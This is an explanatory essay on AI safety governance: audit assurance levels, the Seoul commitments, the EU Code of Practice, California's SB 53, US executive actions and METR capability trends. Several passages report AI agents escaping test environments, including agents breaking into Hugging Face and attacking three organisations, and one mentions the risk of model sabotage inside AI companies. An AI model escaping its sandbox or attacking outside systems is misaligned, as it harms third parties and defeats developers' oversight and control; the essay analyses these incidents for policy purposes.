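Because two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier AI and Level 2 soon for the leading developers.

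At Level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so an auditor may be unable to tell when a company hides test results, as Boeing did with its simulator findings. Whistleblowers and penalties for false statements would have to provide some of the protection.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit to lapse automatically when the facts behind it change. If an auditor approved a model on condition that it couldn't use the internet, for example, the approval would end when the developer connected it. They propose a non-profit to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after Enron collapsed. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, but they are open about how little current audits can prove.

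Companies can also audit themselves. Internal auditors are usually employees, but they report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three things they could check:

- **The model**, including whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly.
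- **The systems around it**, such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft. These change more slowly, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills needed.
- **The company's decisions**, including who can approve a release and who can overrule them. This is the cheapest to audit and stays valid longest, but a company with excellent procedures can still have a dangerous model.

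An internal auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's partial pause on Astra satisfied the clause in its framework about halting development, but outsiders could not see enough to tell. Gomez and colleagues suggest a mixed team, with a permanent chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. That would limit how many outsiders see secrets, but the chief auditor would still depend on the company for a salary. Boeing's delegated engineers had the same problem, so internal audit is better as a supplement to outside scrutiny than as a replacement.

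### Self-regulation or licensing

Critics of self-regulation object mainly to the conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded AI tester to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune's Eye on AI newsletter that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

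Supporters reply that an industry body can pay enough to attract experts and can start work before Congress passes a law. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks Hassabis's idea is better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Kahn suspects it may be the most this administration will accept. That is a reasonable case for a temporary arrangement. But once a voluntary body exists, companies can cite it as a reason not to pass a law, so Bengio's request for a timetable seems well justified.

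Licensing also has critics. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information they need, and that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic's safeguards are also a response to the fear that officials would favour some companies over others. A government that can block any model could use that threat to punish a developer it dislikes. Khan warns that audits and evaluations could burden start-ups just as they become able to compete with the largest labs.

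Advocates of licensing answer these objections by proposing limits on it. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt small companies, and a developer could challenge a decision in court. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government act in an emergency that existing standards don't cover, but a court would have to review the decision promptly. Courts could check favouritism better if the criterion were public and specific, because a judge could then compare how the agency had treated two similar models.

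The 737 MAX gives some support to both sides. The FAA had a clear legal power to refuse approval and still approved a dangerous aircraft, so licensing doesn't guarantee safety when the regulator depends too much on the manufacturer. But once the danger was undeniable, the FAA could ground every MAX in the country in a day and keep them on the ground for 20 months, whereas a voluntary body could only have asked airlines to stop flying them.

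A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would split the work so that no AI company pays for the process that defines "safe". Companies would instead fund testing equipment that any evaluator could use. This would remove the most troubling conflict of interest while still using the industry's money for testing, the most expensive part. Governments or charities would have to pay for writing the standards, which should cost much less.

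## Putting the criteria into pledges, codes and laws

Governments and developers have put safety criteria for AI into voluntary pledges, a European code of practice, American state laws and a White House accord. These texts often have similar wording, but they differ in whether an outsider could tell that a company had missed a criterion and in what would happen if it had.

| Text | Whom it covers | Can an outsider check the criterion? | If a company misses it |
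|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies that signed | Only where a company's own thresholds are clear | Bad publicity |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and of others the Commission adds | The Commission can, but the public sees a summary at most | Fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
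| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Only where the company's published framework is specific | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Models above a secret level of hacking ability | No | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary |
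| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies that signed | The deadlines, but not the safety of a model | No announced penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Companies that signed | No | Unclear |

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, and four more joined later. The original signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

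Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced. If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should also explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. The text ends with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

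That last sentence comes close to requiring a true safety criterion. But the companies chose the thresholds themselves, with advice from their governments "as appropriate", and nobody was assigned to judge whether they had kept their commitments.

Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other twelve had, but mostly with the loosely worded thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that no standardised external audits check whether companies follow their frameworks. So for many thresholds, outsiders still can't assess whether a company has breached them.

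Governments also fell short of their promise. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They had not agreed on any by the end of the Paris summit.

The pledge's one lasting effect was that more companies adopted safety frameworks. Only a few had one before the Seoul summit, but twelve did by the end of 2025, and legislators could build on these.

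### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms on a large scale. The act doesn't explain how to decide whether such a risk is acceptable. It leaves the details to a code of practice organised by the European Commission's AI Office.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and other participants could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the act's duties for these models began. Developers had separate workshops with the drafters, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access. The first draft's list of risks that every company must assess included large-scale discrimination, but the final list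 has four items: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The Code requires each company to divide every systemic risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Code sets no level of acceptable risk, but the company must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and must allow a safety margin. The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

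In the invented fraud example, one company might set its limit at a 6 percent success rate for fraudsters and another at 12 percent. Both limits are measurable, so an inspector could tell whether either company had exceeded its own. The Code doesn't determine which limit is right, but the AI Office can challenge a weak justification for a limit, which nobody had the authority to do under the Seoul commitments.

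The public can check much less. Companies send their full frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where publishing them helps reduce the risk. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues found vague were the public ones. Companies may have given the AI Office more precise versions, but outsiders can't tell.

Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the duties in the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

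### The first test of the EU's powers

The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first real test of the rules. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

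Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent loose on the internet was in those conditions. The companies could reply that the act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, not for escapes. Stanciuc mentions that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

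If the companies win this argument, the Code's conditions on development will be hard to enforce before a model is released. That would be a serious gap, because Anthropic expects that a model is most likely to carry out serious sabotage inside an AI company.

### California's law

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

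SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. It sets no general test of whether a model is safe enough. Developers must explain any important change to their framework within 30 days. The state's attorney general can ask a court to fine a developer that breaks its own framework.

The law does define a catastrophe, in a passage reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The developer must consider any "foreseeable and material risk" that its model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition sets a threshold for severity but gives no probability. The threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths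 or serious injuries. A company could therefore follow a framework built on OpenAI's definition and still overlook a danger that California counts as catastrophic.

The law enforces a company's own framework, so it can be no more exact than that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI wrote the framework, so it is awkward for the company to rely on its ambiguity. But a court might accept the explanation, and a vaguer framework would have been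 even easier to defend.

The fine is small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under the EU's rules, the same company could face a fine of up to $600 million:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

Even a small fine would come with a public finding that the company had broken its word, which could matter to customers, insurers and courts hearing other claims. But that probably wouldn't be enough on its own to stop a release worth billions.

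### Making "trust but verify" work

Under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies some means of checking them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see this as a way to ease a dilemma much like Collingridge's, because the law produces evidence about risks that can inform a better law later.

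Much depends on how officials carry out SB 53. Singer and colleagues point to three early choices: which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how the state sorts the incident information it receives. They also want California to build up its ability to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Their support for the approach should be read with some caution, because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the earlier state report that proposed it and now works at Anthropic, and another works for the state office that receives the incident reports. Still, they are clear that further policy should follow SB 53.

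The checking is least developed for models that companies use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds little guidance on what developers should disclose about these models, even though California, New York and the EU Code all call for private periodic reports. It suggests that the reports cover what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who makes the decisions. A regulator needs all four because, for example, a report that a model can write malicious code is of little use unless the regulator also knows whether the model has access to the company's servers.

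New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and removed the ban. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

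Legislators in both California and New York voted for a general safety test, "unreasonable risk", that their governors would not accept. Unreasonable risk would have been hard to measure, but a court could have applied the test to a company whose own framework was too weak. The laws that replaced the test mainly require a company to follow its own framework, even if that framework is weak.

### Which models a law covers

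A law needs a simple way to identify the models it covers before anyone has tested them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this and the Commission can add models below that threshold. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A common estimate of training operations multiplies six by the number of adjustable values in the model and by the number of text fragments it learns from. For a model with 500 billion values and 20 trillion fragments, that gives:

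6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁵

The EU's rules for systemic risk would cover this model, but California's and New York's would not.

Both states also apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California still requires smaller frontier developers to publish some information about new models, but not to write a framework (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The revenue threshold spares start-ups a good deal of paperwork, but it also exempts from the main duties a company that has a very capable model and billions from investors but few customers. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would close that gap by counting research spending too.

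The main advantage of computing power and revenue is that they are easy to verify, but neither measures danger. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses, and a company's income has no bearing on whether its agents stay in their test environment.

### The American federal path

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It requires federal agencies to measure a dangerous ability directly, by developing a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

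That decision creates no obligations. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had a much longer review period and that the final version followed months of infighting within the administration.

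The benchmark may be better than any public one, since the agency knows a lot about cyberattacks. But the threshold is secret and the White House has not published its framework for the reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether a released model exceeded the threshold.

After the summer's escapes, the administration turned to the companies' internal controls. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: measures to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

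Most of the accord is procedure. The closest it comes to a safety criterion is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. An outsider could recognise a failure, because the victim might notice the break-in, but the accord doesn't specify what a company must do after one. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no mechanism for enforcing it.

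In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor. However, the auditors will start before the standards are due, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing.

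LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that it is also unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The task force that negotiated the dates has told AI companies to report incidents, but it has no authority from Congress, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It may still influence companies, since few want a public quarrel with the White House.

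### International texts

The international texts are broader and vaguer. In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. The companies promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stay under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Their wording is also too vague for an inspector to fail a model for breaching them.

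Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a Manchester Compact between governments, which Britain would pursue while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The checks could give it some force if governments also agree on what to check.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included it, so the two governments could disagree about what they agreed to. Talks like these may make a later treaty possible, but they have not yet produced commitments that can be verified.

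### Speed and candour

Supporters of voluntary terms can point to their speed. The six companies signed the White House accord about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By contrast, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had already made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, according to Duball.

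Legislation isn't always so slow. California's legislature introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the law was in force within a year. The accord was quick partly because it leaves out the hard parts, such as what an auditor should count as a failure.

One argument for keeping commitments voluntary is that companies write more openly when nobody can punish them for it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that voluntary terms let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. SB 53 gives companies a reason to write less openly, because a precise promise makes them easier to fine. Anthropic responded by writing a separate document to comply with the law and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

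But the most exact promises were gone before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had dropped the numbers in its testing rules more than a year earlier. The lack of penalties may have encouraged the company to publish those numbers in 2023, but it also made them easy to withdraw.

The free-market Cato Institute supports the accord with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

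### Enforcement and equal treatment

Companies' record on earlier pledges is the best evidence for making the terms compulsory. Wang and colleagues examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

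These scores understate what the companies did. Most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies with a zero for security mostly don't develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. It is still a problem that careful researchers could not find out whether the companies had kept their pledges, because the pledges were so vague and so few companies reported on them.

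At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers made a promise that was easier to check, agreeing to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

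Keeping a pledge may not make a company safe, either. OpenAI had the highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues, and its agents later broke into Hugging Face. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce such risks. His claim seems too strong, since OpenAI tightened its monitoring without a court order, but it did so after the break-in.

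Equal treatment is the other main argument for law. A company that delays a model under a voluntary pledge may lose customers to one that never signed, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for loosening its policy. A law can hold both kinds of company to the same terms. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes California's legislators, who found that some developers already published frameworks but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". In Europe, Meta could refuse to sign the Code but is still subject to the AI Act.

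SB 53 achieves only part of this equality, because it requires every large developer to keep its promises but lets some promise less than others. Legislators could narrow the gap without choosing a risk level themselves by requiring each framework to state the probability and severity of harm that the company will not exceed, and to set a passing score for each test before anyone runs it. An attorney general could then compare the results with the published numbers, and companies with unusually lax limits would have to defend them in public.

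## Keeping criteria in step with capability

A passing score that a regulator and a developer agree on today may be useless in two years, because AI models improve faster than governments usually revise safety rules. Experience with older technologies shows that a checkable criterion can take a long time to develop, and at the current rate of progress AI can change a lot in that time.

### How long criteria have taken

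The table measures regulatory lag from the year the public could first buy the product or service. The first binding rule is the earliest rule with legal force that a government wrote for that technology. The last date marks the first numerical limit or required trial aimed at a main danger, even if regulators issued it only as guidance. The dates are for the United States, except those of the EU's AI rules.

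| Technology | First wide use | First binding rule | First numerical or trial-based criterion | Lag from use to criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1914 (a Florida airline) | 1926 | 1982 (probabilities of system failure) | 68 years |
| Medicines | By the 1870s (national brands of patent medicine) | 1906 | 1969 (well-controlled trials) | At least 90 years |
| Nuclear power | 1957 (the Shippingport plant) | 1954 (licences for civilian reactors) | 1986 (safety goals, never binding) | 29 years |
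| Frontier AI | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 2025 | None | 4 years so far |
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 (insulin from modified bacteria) | 1976 | 1976 (a limit on escape from the laboratory) | 6 years before use |

Counting from different dates, or counting different rules, would change these figures a good deal. Medicines took only 21 years if the count starts with the 1948 streptomycin trial. Nuclear regulators had numerical limits on routine radiation from the start, and only the limit on accidents came late. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, though they mostly concern content.

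AI rules have come quickly when measured in years, but some technologies change far more in a year than others. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began less than three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas aviation's first binding rule took twelve years. Nuclear regulators had 29 years to adjust as reactor output grew about 20-fold, from 60 megawatts at Shippingport in 1957 to the largest American reactors of 1986.

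### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is the only technology in the table whose numerical criterion came before its first wide use. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and grow them in bacteria. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked laboratories to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger.

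The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grant. Some experiments required bacteria so weakened that no more than 1 in 100 million could carry the new DNA outside the laboratory. The NIH set this numerical criterion before anyone had measured the danger it was meant to control.

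Researchers then tested for the danger. In one set of experiments, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice.

Early rules still hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech used chemically made DNA, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and succeeded first. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

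The NIH had two advantages that an AI regulator lacks. It could enforce its rules through grants, whereas frontier AI developers raise their own money. It also regulated experiments years before anyone had a product to sell, while AI companies already have customers and investors who would object to a similar pause. Still, the episode shows that a regulator can start with strict rules based on a guess and correct them within a few years, if someone does the experiments needed to test that guess.

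### How fast AI is moving

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of human task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A standards process that takes two years would therefore see growth of:

2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100-fold

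The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original estimate of the long-run trend was a doubling every six to seven months.

| Time needed to agree a standard | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |

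*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent error would still put the two-year figure anywhere between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and gives a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. Doubling every 3.6 months would have taken the best models to roughly 70 hours by November, but METR's figure for the best public models was then 27 hours. METR had switched to a newer, harder set of tasks, so the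 shortfall doesn't refute the trend, but it is a good reason to treat "a hundredfold" as a rough guide.

Forecasting a year ahead is just as difficult, and a standards committee would need to forecast twice as far. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes predicting in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low. The November figure was 27 hours, close to the January prediction, but the tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose.

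### What the growth rate means for risk

A time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and most of METR's tasks involve software, so a hundredfold longer horizon does not mean a hundredfold greater risk. One of the method's main authors notes in a post for METR (2026) that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires reading a computer screen. The author also warns that a 50 percent success rate is too low to automate work that has to be right nearly every time. This limitation is less reassuring for misuse, since an attacker can often try again.

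Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another.

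Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

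These are strong reasons not to read the trend as a measure of danger. But risk can also rise faster than the trend. Suppose a certain cyberattack takes an expert 40 hours of connected work. Raising the length of task a model can complete from 2 hours to 10 may add little to the danger, while raising it from 20 to 80 may let a beginner carry out the whole attack.

The growth rate is a better guide to how soon a test will become too easy. Suppose the hardest task in a new test takes a person 100 hours and the best model has a horizon of 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model will reach 100 hours in about seven months. METR's older set of tasks is already unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Replacements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates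 that timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost over a million dollars.

### Fixed goals and late standards

Adaptive regulation means rules designed to be revised. One approach is to fix a goal in law and put the details in guidance that officials or engineers can change more easily. European lift law works this way, and the EU's AI Act copies the arrangement for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or control the safety of a machine. The act sets broad duties and leaves the details to technical standards.

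The standards did not arrive in time. The Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request.

Legislators had meanwhile postponed the duties. The rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. According to the amending law's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

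The Commission had wanted the duties to start only once the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Waiting for the standards would protect companies from duties that nobody can yet explain in detail. But companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, so waiting would also let them delay the law by working slowly. A fixed date avoids that problem, but the standards may again not be ready in time.

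Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendment mostly bought time and left the act's excessive demands in place. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) raises the separate concern that outsiders can't see enough of how the standards bodies work. The standards will largely decide what the law requires in practice, which is a reason for more openness even though it could slow the drafting.

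The delay is evidence of how long detailed standards take when many countries and companies write them together. The delayed standards don't directly concern frontier models. They cover uses such as sorting job applications, and software that does this doesn't become more dangerous because another model can finish longer programming tasks. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and relies on the Code of Practice instead.

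### Reviews, triggers and expiry dates

Legislators can also schedule reviews. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year. The 2026 amendment cited that duty when it added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect in December. A review does not always lead to a change. In California, a state department will recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. At the current rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in the year between reviews.

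A trigger tied to measured capability does not depend on a schedule, and company safety frameworks already use such triggers. Their main weakness is that the measurements are uncertain. Suppose a rule applies at a time horizon of 40 hours and estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. To be reasonably sure of acting in time, the regulator has to act when the estimate reaches 20 hours, which at the current rate is 3.6 months before it reaches 40. Companies would complain, with some justification, that many of the models affected were still below the limit.

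Much of the evidence may also belong to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusions.

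The result shows how hard a trigger can be to apply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic may measure progress differently, but METR's estimate falls on the threshold and its range extends to both sides, so it can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

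Expiry dates force a decision, because a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees runs for five years at a time, and before each renewal the agency and the companies negotiate new targets for review times. This keeps the targets current, but it gives the companies leverage, since the FDA would lose many of its reviewers if the law lapsed. Renewal can also fail, as it did in July 2023, when Congress let its security rules for high-risk chemical plants expire although the danger of terrorists obtaining the chemicals remained.

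For AI, it would be safer to put the expiry date on the approval rather than on the rule. If a regulator approved a model for six months and then did nothing, the developer would have to stop selling it or submit new evidence. A regulator's delay would then hurt the company, so regulators would need enough staff to decide on time.

### Changes approved in advance

Since 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices get some future changes approved along with the original product. Ordinarily a company has to return to the FDA before making a significant change, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains on new data. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for changes to AI software list the expected changes, explain how the maker will test each one, and assess what could go wrong.

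For example, a company might make a program that finds strokes on brain scans. The approved plan might let the company retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 95 of every 100 strokes and raises no more false alarms than before. If the new version passes, the company can release it to hospitals without applying again. Looking for tumours as well would be a new use and would need a new approval.

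The tests have to account for repeated attempts. If a test wrongly passes a harmful update one time in 20, and the maker tries 20 harmful updates, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Comparing each version with the one originally approved, rather than with the previous version, also keeps small declines in safety from adding up unnoticed.

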